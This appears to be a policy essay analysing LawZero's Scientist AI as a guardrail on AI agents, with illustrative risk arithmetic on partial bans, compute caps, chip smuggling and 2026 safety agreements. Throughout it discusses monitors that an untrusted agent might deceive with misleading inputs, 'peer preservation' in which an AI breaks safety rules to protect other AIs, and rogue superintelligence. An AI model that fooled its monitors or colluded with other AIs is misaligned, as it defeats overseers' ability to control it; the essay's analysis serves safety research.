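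Companies already use AI models to monitor their agents, so Scientist AI deserves credit only for improving on those monitors. Its designers expect it to be more honest. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human text may explain "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. A monitor with this tendency would be a poor check on an agent much like itself. Bengio also argues that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to cooperate. A monitor without goals would have no such reason, though an agent might still fool it.

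### How much risk it could remove

The effect of a guardrail depends on who uses it and how well it works:

Share of risk removed = adopters' share of the risk × share of that risk the guardrail prevents

Suppose, for illustration, that builders who would adopt the guardrail account for 60% of the total risk from agents, and that the guardrail would prevent half of that risk. It would then remove 30% of the total (60% × 50%). Even a perfect guardrail would leave the 40% that comes from everyone else. If existing monitors would have prevented 30% of the adopters' risk anyway, Scientist AI would add only the other 20 percentage points, which is 12% of the total (60% × 20%).

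Companies that adopt the guardrail probably account for less of the risk than their share of the world's agents would suggest, because careful companies are more likely to want one. The guardrail could also lead them to take more risks. If a company halves the risk from each agent but then runs twice as many, its total risk stays the same.

The formula works well only when the risks are small. If adopters have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and everyone else independently has a 4% chance, the total risk is about 9.8%. Halving the adopters' risk cuts the total to about 6.9%, close to the 30% reduction in the example. But if each group has a 90% chance, the total is 99%, and halving the adopters' risk lowers it only to 94.5%, because the other group would probably still cause a catastrophe. The second half of the dilemma is therefore most convincing to someone already nearly sure that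 a builder outside anyone's influence will cause a disaster.

### Who would adopt it

Ordinary companies have some reason to use a guardrail, since an agent that leaks customer records is bad for business. Their customers could also use one. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article about LawZero's plans, describes the goal as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI. A bank, for example, could check an agent's actions before they affected any accounts, even if the agent's developer objected.

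But the bank could check only the agents that worked for it, not the ones a developer runs internally, which may matter more. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio's most urgent request to the companies was that they stop using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI.

Bengio compares the race between companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts rationally for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose a guardrail costs a company $50 million a year in computing and delays, and halves a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company $4 billion. The guardrail would save the company an average of $20 million a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the same accident would cost everyone else $100 billion, the guardrail would save the public an average of $500 million a year. If courts made the company pay for the wider damage, it might buy the guardrail,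 even in a country with no law against agents.

A company under pressure might also install the guardrail but set the threshold so high that it rarely blocked anything. The company would count as an adopter, but its agents would be almost as dangerous as before.

Some builders would refuse a guardrail even if it were free, including anyone who wants AI to replace humanity. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also mentioned operators who do not understand how great the danger is. A trustworthy forecast of what an agent would do might lead those operators to change course, but it would do little to deter someone who wants a disaster.

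### What the 2026 safety case proves

A guardrail would be worse than useless if it systematically let harmful actions through while people relied on it. The proof that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 addresses this danger. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with its outputs filtered, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. Their main theorem is

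P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

When all possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar errors on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

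The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C times what it was before, so it is at most C × R. The overall share can't be higher than the highest share in any group, so it is also at most C × R.

It is hard to show that C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. They acknowledge that they have not shown that R is small in any specific scenario, and that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

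The fraction of 10^(−20,000) in Bengio and colleagues' chatbot example depends on the errors being independent. If a single misconception about what harms vulnerable people caused all the errors, the fraction could be as high as 1%. They present the figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if errors tend to occur together, it is much less obvious that R is small.

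Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training networks from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would be strong evidence against the claim, but it could still be false if they found none.

The safety case also requires that nobody has rigged the training data or the system's starting assumptions. Danger is measured by the best estimate that the data allow. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a guardrail that accurately reports that estimate will miss the hazard and still be safe by the theorem's definition. Small risks can also add up. Ten outputs that each raised the odds of harm by half would all pass a threshold of 1, but together they could raise the odds about 58-fold. Developers would have to show separately that the total stays within the limit.

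The most serious gap for a guardrail is that the theorem does not cover inputs designed to mislead the predictor, which an untrusted agent might produce. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to resist some of these inputs, because it treats untrusted text as a record of what somebody said, not as an instruction to obey, but they leave the question to future work. The safety case therefore gives some reason to think the guardrail won't collude with a dangerous agent, but little reason to think the agent can't deceive it.

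They had conceded in 2025 that more research was needed to determine whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. They suspected that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers design the agent itself. LawZero can't impose such limits on other developers' agents.

LawZero's announcement of the proof, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), fairly describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions. But Iulian Serban, a senior director at LawZero, also calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems there, which goes well beyond what the theorem shows.

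### What exists so far

Much of the design has not been built. The safety case gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that turns raw text into statements with their sources attached. One experiment on LawZero's research list tested whether existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, and they did so easily. This may help researchers understand whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test a guardrail.

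According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which could quickly show whether honesty improves but would lose the mathematical guarantees. Be Giant reports that LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. If that guardrail is an adapted language model, as the short-term plan from 2025 suggests, the theorem won't apply to it.

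A guardrail also can't prevent harm that happens before it is ready. If a third of the danger came before then, the 30% reduction in the example would shrink to 20%. The reduction would be smaller still if LawZero failed to raise the billions it needs to keep up with the leading agents, because a much less capable guardrail would probably miss more.

### Defence against builders who refuse

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that a guardrail would stop everyone. They wrote in 2025 that regulations and treaties can reduce the risks of a rogue superintelligence but "cannot remove them entirely", and that humanity may need a safe agentic superintelligence to defend itself. The rogue system might be a converted Scientist AI.

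Bengio and colleagues concede much of the dilemma, because the proposed defence against a determined builder is an agent, and a system that only answers questions can't replace it. But they think Scientist AI could still help researchers work towards a safe superintelligence, though they leave open whether anyone can build one.

Three things would have to go right for this to work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safe superintelligence is possible, a 20% chance that Scientist AI then helps people build one in time, and a 50% chance that it then stops the rogue system. The defence would have a 5% chance of succeeding, which would remove 3.5 percentage points of the 70% of risk left by the guardrail. If each step had an 80% chance, the defence would have a 51% chance of succeeding and would remove about 36 points, more than the guardrail did. These figures are illustrative too, and nobody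 has good evidence for any of them.

Some defences don't require superintelligence. LawZero expects Scientist AI to help with research in cybersecurity, among other fields. If it found flaws in widely used software and people fixed them, that software would be harder for any agent to attack, including agents whose builders had refused the guardrail. Where no law restricts agents, ordinary agents could do much of the same work. Scientist AI would add the most where people had reason to distrust those agents' results.

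A superintelligence strong enough to stop every rogue agent would also give whoever controlled it enormous power over everyone else. Even if a worldwide ban had failed, a few willing countries could form the coalition Bengio wants and share control of the superintelligence. But they would have to trust each other to keep an agreement about AI just after governments had failed to pass or enforce one.

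## What does Scientist AI add when a ban binds only some builders?

A coalition of willing countries could stop its own developers from building dangerous agents, but not those elsewhere. Its ban would therefore work only partly, whereas the dilemma assumes that a ban either holds or fails. The enforcement level of such a ban is the share of the dangerous activity that it stops.

### Ten builders

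Imagine that ten organisations are building dangerous agents, and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

If a ban binds eight of the ten and they all obey it, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98² = 4.0%

The ban removes nearly four-fifths of the risk without Scientist AI. To lower the remaining 4.0% risk, Scientist AI has to change what the two builders outside the ban do. It might lead one of them, or its government, to accept the ban, or make one of them safer, for example by providing a guardrail.

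| What happens | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| There is no ban | 18.3% |
| A ban binds eight builders | 4.0% |
| The ban binds eight, and Scientist AI draws in a ninth | 2.0% |
| The ban binds eight, and Scientist AI halves the risk from one of the others | 3.0% |
| The ban binds eight, but one of them secretly breaks it | 5.9% |

The fact that bans can partly work therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma. A defender of the dilemma can call the remaining 4.0% a failure of the ban and reply that Scientist AI does nothing about it. That reply is wrong only if Scientist AI makes another builder stop or become safer. The compliant countries would also benefit from Scientist AI's science, but they would under a complete ban too.

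Permitting Scientist AI could also add to the risk. In the last row, it draws in one outsider but helps one of the eight to build an agent in secret, so two builders are still active and the risk is back at 4.0%.

Drawing in one more builder lowers the total risk more when fewer others are still active. If a builder's own risk is p, and S is the chance that everyone else gets through the year without a catastrophe, stopping that builder lowers the total risk by p × S. If each builder's risk is 2%, the reduction is 1.7 percentage points with nine others active (S = 0.83) and 2.0 points with one other active (S = 0.98).

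The difference is much larger if agents are more dangerous. If each builder has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten does is 97.2%, and stopping one builder lowers it by only 1.2 points. Once a ban has stopped eight, stopping a ninth lowers the risk from 51% to 30%. Scientist AI could therefore be almost useless without a ban but very useful alongside a partial one, a case the dilemma leaves out.

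These figures depend on the builders' risks being independent. If they all trained agents by the same flawed method, and it failed everywhere at once or not at all, the risk would be 2% whether there were ten builders or two, so neither the ban nor a ninth member would lower it. The risks are probably partly correlated, since the leading companies use similar methods but run different systems.

The builders are also unlikely to be equally dangerous, and the careful ones will probably accept a ban first. If the two that refuse each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk is 9.8%, and persuading one of them to join would remove almost half of it. But reckless builders are harder to persuade, and Scientist AI appeals most to people who already worry about agents.

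### When only some countries take part

A ban in some countries leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. In September Bengio stressed that all companies, particularly American ones, must comply with future restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A ban without the United States would not cover several of the most capable builders.

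Companies and researchers could also move to a country without a ban. If one of the eight builders in the example moved abroad and kept building, the risk would rise to 5.9%, the same as if it had stayed and cheated. Some companies and researchers might stay if Scientist AI gave them legal work on powerful AI. That is more plausible for researchers who want to cure diseases than for a company whose revenue comes from automating office work.

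Countries with a ban could put pressure on outside companies by refusing to buy their agents. A company could keep its customers in those countries by selling them Scientist AI, while still selling agents to everyone else. To make it stop building agents altogether, the lost sales would have to be worth more than its business in the rest of the world. The same market power might be enough to get a smaller change, such as adding a guardrail, if the countries made that a condition of doing any business with them.

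### When only some companies are bound

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could act against a single company. The government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls (Fortune, 2026). It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before the models became available. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented and traces the episode to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had formidable hacking abilities.

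Those controls had real force, but they limited access to two finished models, which is much narrower than a limit on building agents. A company can keep running a model internally when the public can't use it, and Anthropic's competitors could keep building.

Restricting one company can achieve very little if its competitors take over its business. In the ten-builder example, stopping one builder lowers the total risk from 18.3% to 16.6%. But if the other nine take over all of its work and each one's risk rises in proportion, from 2% to 2.2%, the total risk returns to 18.3%.

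Scientist AI could limit this shift by giving the restricted company something else to sell, but few businesses that want an agent would settle for a predictor. Unrestricted companies may be more likely to use it, as a guardrail on their agents. They have more reason to install one after seeing a government take a competitor's product off the market, because it might protect them from similar treatment.

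The leading companies may prefer a rule that applies to everyone. At the beginning of December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. A company can sincerely want limits on the whole industry and still oppose one that would bind only itself.

### When only large systems are covered

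A size threshold leaves everyone below it free to continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews thresholds in laws and treaty proposals that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ training operations. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in a week, so they would reach the lowest threshold in about 17 hours. A well-equipped university laboratory could cross that threshold, while only very large developers could cross the highest.

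The threshold also serves different purposes in different proposals. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to define models with "systemic risk", and a US executive order under President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Both imposed duties on developers without banning the models. Other proposals have several tiers. One would allow models above 10²³ operations only in a joint international laboratory and prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

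Such a joint laboratory could be one of the exempt sites for training a large Scientist AI, at least up to the final limit. Its purpose already included AI safety research.

Small builders below the threshold are a harder problem. If a cap stopped all ten large builders but left 100 small ones, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total yearly risk would be 9.5%. Persuading one of them to stop would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a guardrail halved the risk from 50 of them, the total would fall to 7.2%. To reach that many builders, Scientist AI would have to be cheap and easy to obtain. That conflicts with keeping its weights on secure machines, unless small builders agree to send their agents' proposed actions to someone else's server for approval.

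Training thresholds also miss some of what makes agents dangerous. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model after training it once, and a swarm of agents carried out the Hugging Face breach. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count computing power used to improve or run a model after initial training. If it doesn't, a builder can stay under the limit and still make its agents more capable. A guardrail could help because it checks actions regardless of the model's size.

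Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The treaty proposals therefore include regular reviews of the threshold, at least once a year in one case. Two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite suggest a review every couple of months.

### Leakage through smuggled chips

Any of these restrictions would suffer from leakage, meaning agent development that continues anyway. The closest existing comparison is the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China despite US export restrictions. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so any total is an estimate with a wide range.

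The effectiveness of a cap on computing power depends more on how many chips get past controls than on their share of all chips. At the same rate as before, 100 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 16 weeks, enough to reach the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence. A control that stopped 99% of a million chips would still let 10,000 through. In those 16 weeks, one buyer with all 10,000 could train a model with 100 times as much computation as the treaty allows. If 100 buyers had 100 chips each and worked separately, each could only just reach the limit in that time.

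An inspector therefore needs to know how many smuggled chips there are, who has them, and whether they are connected. A large cluster uses a lot of electricity and is harder to hide than a few racks of machines, so a control that misses many chips might still stop the largest training runs while letting small builders continue.

Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to how much an agent ban would leak. Export controls keep chips out of one country while the same chips remain legal in many others, so smugglers have plenty of places to buy them. A worldwide limit on who may own large numbers of chips would leave fewer such places. But someone has to carry a chip across a border, while a thief can copy a finished model's weights over a network. Agents could therefore leak either less or more than chips do.

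Scientist AI would by itself do little to stop smuggling, because it needs the same chips as an agent. A treaty could offer countries shared use of a large Scientist AI in return for inspections, and some buyers might then have less reason to smuggle. But buyers who want chips to build agents would still have a reason to smuggle them.

### What binds anyone in December 2026

Several governments and companies made promises about advanced AI in the last four months of 2026, but none of the main agreements sets a binding limit on who may build or run AI agents.

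President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That comes close to a limit on agents' behaviour, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

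The accord had no dates until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to hold a board review by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

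The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a more international list of supporters. Six governments signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and LawZero joined as a civil-society supporter. The later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed.

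Developers who signed the declaration promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. That would help stop an agent that started misbehaving, as long as the developer still controlled it. The developers also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment could matter a great deal if an authority set a standard that dangerous agents couldn't meet, but the declaration contains no ban, licence or cap.

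*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord, so they have made some promises about safety. No Chinese company signed either agreement.

Other governments have asked for more. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Their statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland also published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and asked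 countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

| Initiative | Who has agreed | What it would do about agents |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six US companies | Voluntary controls against unintended access to systems |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and several companies | Voluntary shutdown mechanisms |
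| September call for control | 21 countries and the European Commission | Possibly mandatory tests, if governments adopt them |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Unknown |

Mandatory testing would restrict agents if developers had to pass a test before building or releasing one. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as warning that tests can't certify a system as safe, but a government could still use tests to stop models that showed dangerous abilities. For now, the United States has chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which it finished in August but declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

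In the ten-builder example, these agreements don't require even one builder to stop making agents. They may make some builders safer, which is also how Scientist AI could help soonest. The controls in the White House accord are supposed to do much the same job as a guardrail. However, the companies have promised minimum standards by the end of January 2027, and LawZero aims only to demonstrate its first guardrail sometime that year, so the companies will probably write the standards around the monitors they already have.

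### Would a predictor be enough compensation?

A partial ban is a worse deal for a government than a complete one, because the country gives up its own agents but remains exposed to everyone else's, and its rivals gain an advantage. Scientist AI would have to make up for some of this loss before a reluctant government would join the ban.

The earlier test for accepting a ban needs two changes. R now has to be the value of the risk that the country avoids by stopping its own builders, since it can't count on anyone else to stop. There is also a new cost, D, which is the disadvantage of giving up agents while rivals keep them. As before, C is the value of the lost benefits, and s is the share of them that Scientist AI restores. The government gains from joining if

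R > (1 − s) × C + D

In the example, the country of the ninth builder would lower the world's risk by about 2 percentage points by joining. If it values each point at 10, R is about 20. If agents would bring it benefits worth 30 and it isn't worried about rivals, Scientist AI has to restore at least a third of those benefits to make joining worthwhile. If the country would also lose 10 by falling behind its rivals, Scientist AI has to restore at least two-thirds. If that loss were more than 20, joining wouldn't be worthwhile even if Scientist AI restored all the benefits.

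When a ban binds only some countries, their disadvantage against rivals that still build agents is probably the hardest loss for Scientist AI to make up. Better forecasts and medicines would be valuable, but they wouldn't cancel a rival's advantage in automated hacking or weapons research. Scientist AI's help with cybersecurity could reduce the disadvantage somewhat. The compliant countries could also make it costly to stay outside the ban, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions.

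The bargain looks best for middle-sized countries without a leading AI company. They have fewer builders to stop, and they already depend on foreign technology. In November 2025 Bengio and others warned that countries without their own advanced models, or the computing hardware to train them, would have to choose between "dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). The group wanted middle-sized economies to develop advanced AI together.

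A jointly owned Scientist AI would partly solve that problem, because each member would have a share in a powerful system that no foreign company could switch off. Access to a predictor on American servers would help much less, since the members would still depend on a foreign company. Bengio's warning is also partly about weakness, and even with joint ownership the members might be weaker than countries with agents.

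The countries that a predictor could most easily compensate have the fewest dangerous builders. The United States has the most to give up, and its government has shown little interest in an international bargain. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the American position as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". In mid-September, Trump dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", according to The Korea Times.

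If a government really believes the risk is close to zero, R is also close to zero, so Scientist AI would have to replace nearly everything that agents could offer. Evidence that agents are dangerous would do more to change that government's decision than a better predictor would. Scientist AI's own forecasts of what an agent would do might provide some of that evidence, but only if the government trusted them more than the warnings it had already rejected.

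## Does the answer change if restrictions are temporary or conditional?

A law could block dangerous agents for six years and then fail, but the dilemma's last assumption is that a restriction that works will keep working permanently. After such a failure, people would face the danger the law had postponed, and their chances of avoiding harm could depend on what they had built in the meantime.

### Why restrictions wear out

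A new government can cancel its predecessor's rules. President Biden's executive order, which made developers report very large training runs, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes slower changes that could also weaken support for a restriction. Businesses and armed forces may come to depend on AI, AI companies may gain political power, and a war between the United States and China could make mutual inspections impossible.

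Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these changes, such as the companies' influence. Progress in training methods is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient method. This progress weakens any cap on computing power, because capabilities that once required exceeding the cap will eventually be possible within it.

Suppose a cap allows a hundredth of the computation that a dangerous agent needs today. If the amount needed falls by a factor of a every year, the cap stops working after t years, where

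t = log(100) / log(a)

Estimates of a vary widely. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 for better algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least training.

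| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | How long the hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, algorithms alone | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but a lower cap would be harder to enforce. Ho's best guess is that the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² within two years to stay equally strict. Inspectors would then have to search for a few racks of machines as well as large data centres.

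Progress would probably slow under a cap, because some improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far below any proposed cap.

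Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, which a cap would do less to prevent. A small team could train its model on the output of a larger one that remained legal. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. For such reasons, Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also require limits on AI research. Governments might check compliance by interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the field, but this would work far less well once AI could do the research.

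Separately, running a finished model is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. This doesn't by itself let anyone train a more capable model under a cap, but it lets someone who already has a dangerous agent run more copies of it each year on the same budget.

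### Will Scientist AI be ready in time?

If a restriction has a constant yearly chance h of collapse, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 10%, the restriction has a 59% chance of surviving five years and a 35% chance of surviving ten. If the yearly chance of collapse started at 5% and rose by five percentage points each year, as better training methods made the restriction harder to enforce, those chances would be 44% and 3%.

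If Scientist AI took five years to build, its chance of being finished before the steadier restriction collapsed would also be 59%. Without a restriction, it would have to be finished before somebody built a dangerous agent. If the chance of somebody doing so were 30% each year, a five-year project would finish first only 17% of the time. The restriction would therefore make Scientist AI more than three times as likely to be ready in time.

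Bengio wrote in October 2026 that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. LawZero also needs far more money than it has. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors and planned to grow to more than 200 staff. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy by April. In July, LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources.

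Canada and Germany committed the largest sum in September, up to C$300 million (about US$216 million at the exchange rate The Korea Times gave), according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) says LawZero will spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

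LawZero will have raised about US$250 million if all its expected funding arrives, but Bengio says that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. Even at $2 billion, LawZero would have about an eighth of the money. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions are enough for a proof of concept, which could then persuade companies to pay for larger systems. He also wrote in October that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

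Bengio does not expect the work to take a decade. LawZero intends to release its software for preparing training data first, along with a small guardrail or one adapted from an existing model. It aims to demonstrate its first products in 2027. He told 80,000 Hours that the agentic version "might take more years than months". A restriction with a 10% yearly chance of collapse has an 81% chance of lasting two years, so it would probably outlast the work on a first guardrail. It is much less certain to outlast the work on a full-scale system.

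The benefit of finishing in time depends on what happens after the restrictions collapse. Suppose agents would then have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 30% if Scientist AI was ready to check them. A five-year project would have a 59% chance of finishing before the collapse, so it would lower the overall risk by 5.9 percentage points. A ten-year project would lower it by only 3.5 points.

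A guardrail might help less than this because developers would resume with better training methods. If those methods had become three times as efficient each year for five years, the same chips could do the work of 243 times as many. Companies could quickly build agents much more capable than any that existed before the restriction, and a guardrail designed for the old agents might miss what the new ones were doing. LawZero would have to keep making its system more capable throughout the restriction, with no new agents to test it on.

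### Rules that leave room for Scientist AI

A restriction on agents could speed up work on Scientist AI as well as allow more time for it. If the leading companies could no longer race to build more powerful agents, they would have researchers and chips to spare, and some might use them to develop Scientist AI, which the law would still allow.

But some restrictions would also stop work on Scientist AI. Barnett's plan would limit research that makes AI more capable in general. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained on the same data, because it would learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. A regulator could reasonably decide that the limits cover research on Scientist AI.

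Barnett also classes a system as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. A highly capable Scientist AI would seem to meet that definition, since users can turn it into an agent. The definition is this broad because governments may be unable to undo a decision to allow a model. Deleting it wouldn't reassure other countries, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If a government permitted a large Scientist AI and later regretted it, copies could still exist after the restriction ended.

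### A condition for ending the ban

Some restrictions include a condition for ending them. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The licences Bengio proposed would apply a similar condition to each system individually. Under such a condition, a safe design is still needed even if the restriction works, because the restriction cannot end as intended until somebody finds one.

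Suppose that each year there is a chance q that somebody meets the condition and a chance h that the restriction collapses first. Otherwise it continues for another year. The chance that it eventually ends because somebody met the condition is

q / (q + h)

In the table, the chance of meeting the condition each year is 5% with other research alone and 8% with Scientist AI added. These figures are only illustrative.

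| Yearly chance of collapse | Condition met first, without Scientist AI | Condition met first, with Scientist AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2% | 71% | 80% | 9 points |
| 10% | 33% | 44% | 11 points |
| 50% | 9% | 14% | 5 points |

If the restriction can never collapse, somebody eventually meets the condition with or without Scientist AI, which only shortens the average wait from 20 years to 12.5. If the restriction is very likely to collapse each year, there is rarely time for anyone to meet the condition. Scientist AI makes the most difference when the risk of collapse is between these extremes. The dilemma covers only a restriction that lasts forever and one that fails immediately, where Scientist AI does least to bring about a safe exit.

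### How Scientist AI could help meet it

The agentic version of Scientist AI might pass a safety test one day, but the proof published in July covers only the predictor. How much anyone needs such a design depends on how strict the test is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Bengio that the companies' current methods would more likely than not prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but he considered those odds far too low and wanted 90% or 99%. For deceptive behaviour alone, Bengio wants something like 99.999%.

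If a licence required only slightly better than even odds of safety, a developer might get one without Scientist AI. Tests alone could hardly establish Bengio's figure. Even if it meant at most one failure in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to see about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure to be 95% confident, and the model might still have detected that it was being tested. A very strict standard therefore favours designs whose safety rests partly on mathematical argument, as Bengio intends for Scientist AI.

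Researchers could also use Scientist AI to look for a safe agent design. Bengio and colleagues would use it to investigate whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent with assured safety, and whether that assurance could be certain or only probabilistic. They also want to know whether researchers could proceed in steps, with strong assurance before each step that it would not lead to disaster. As one starting point for a safer agent, they suggest turning a Scientist AI into an agent while keeping its guardrails.

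Safe superintelligence might be impossible to build. Knowing this would also be valuable, because it would give governments a reason to make the ban permanent and to stop companies from spending large sums preparing for it to end.

But the ban would make this research harder, because researchers would have to judge designs for superintelligence using a Scientist AI that was not itself superintelligent. Other scientists would also have to accept the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to question Scientist AI about each step of an argument, as peer reviewers do, but this would not help much if the steps were too hard for them to check. The Statement on Superintelligence also requires public support, which even an excellent proof wouldn't provide.

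A mistaken proof could end the ban too early. In the table, with a 10% yearly chance that the ban collapses, Scientist AI raises the chance that somebody meets the condition before then from 33% to 44%. If a third of the designs approved with its help were actually unsafe, the chance of a safe exit would be just under 30%. That would be lower than the 33% chance without Scientist AI, provided that scientists working without it approved only safe designs.

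### Other ways out, or none

The condition requires a safe system but doesn't specify its design, so researchers might meet it without Scientist AI. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Bengio accepts this and suggests a treaty that would allow advanced AI built with Scientist AI "or whatever else we have strong assurances for". Researchers could develop other methods during a restriction, and Barnett's plan would let them keep using existing AI systems to help. If Scientist AI raised the yearly chance of success from 5% to only 5.5%, the chance of meeting the condition before the restriction collapsed would rise from 33% to about 35%.

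Scientist AI could even lower the chance of success if it took researchers away from something more promising. This is less of a concern if LawZero recruits people who would otherwise be making agents more capable, and Bengio addressed his October appeal to staff at the leading AI companies. There is also a case for trying several approaches while nobody knows which will work, but that is a reason to fund safety research in general, and Scientist AI would have to compete with other approaches for funding.

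A permanent ban needs no plan for lifting it. People who think humanity should never build superintelligence have no use for a tool that helps design it, and might see the research as a threat. Companies that expected a ban to end could keep their chips and staff ready and lobby for early approval.

A ban that is permanent in law may still collapse. If the chance of collapse were only 1% a year, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. A 90% chance would require a yearly risk of about 0.1%, which is very low for a rule that has to survive changes of government and steady improvements in training methods.

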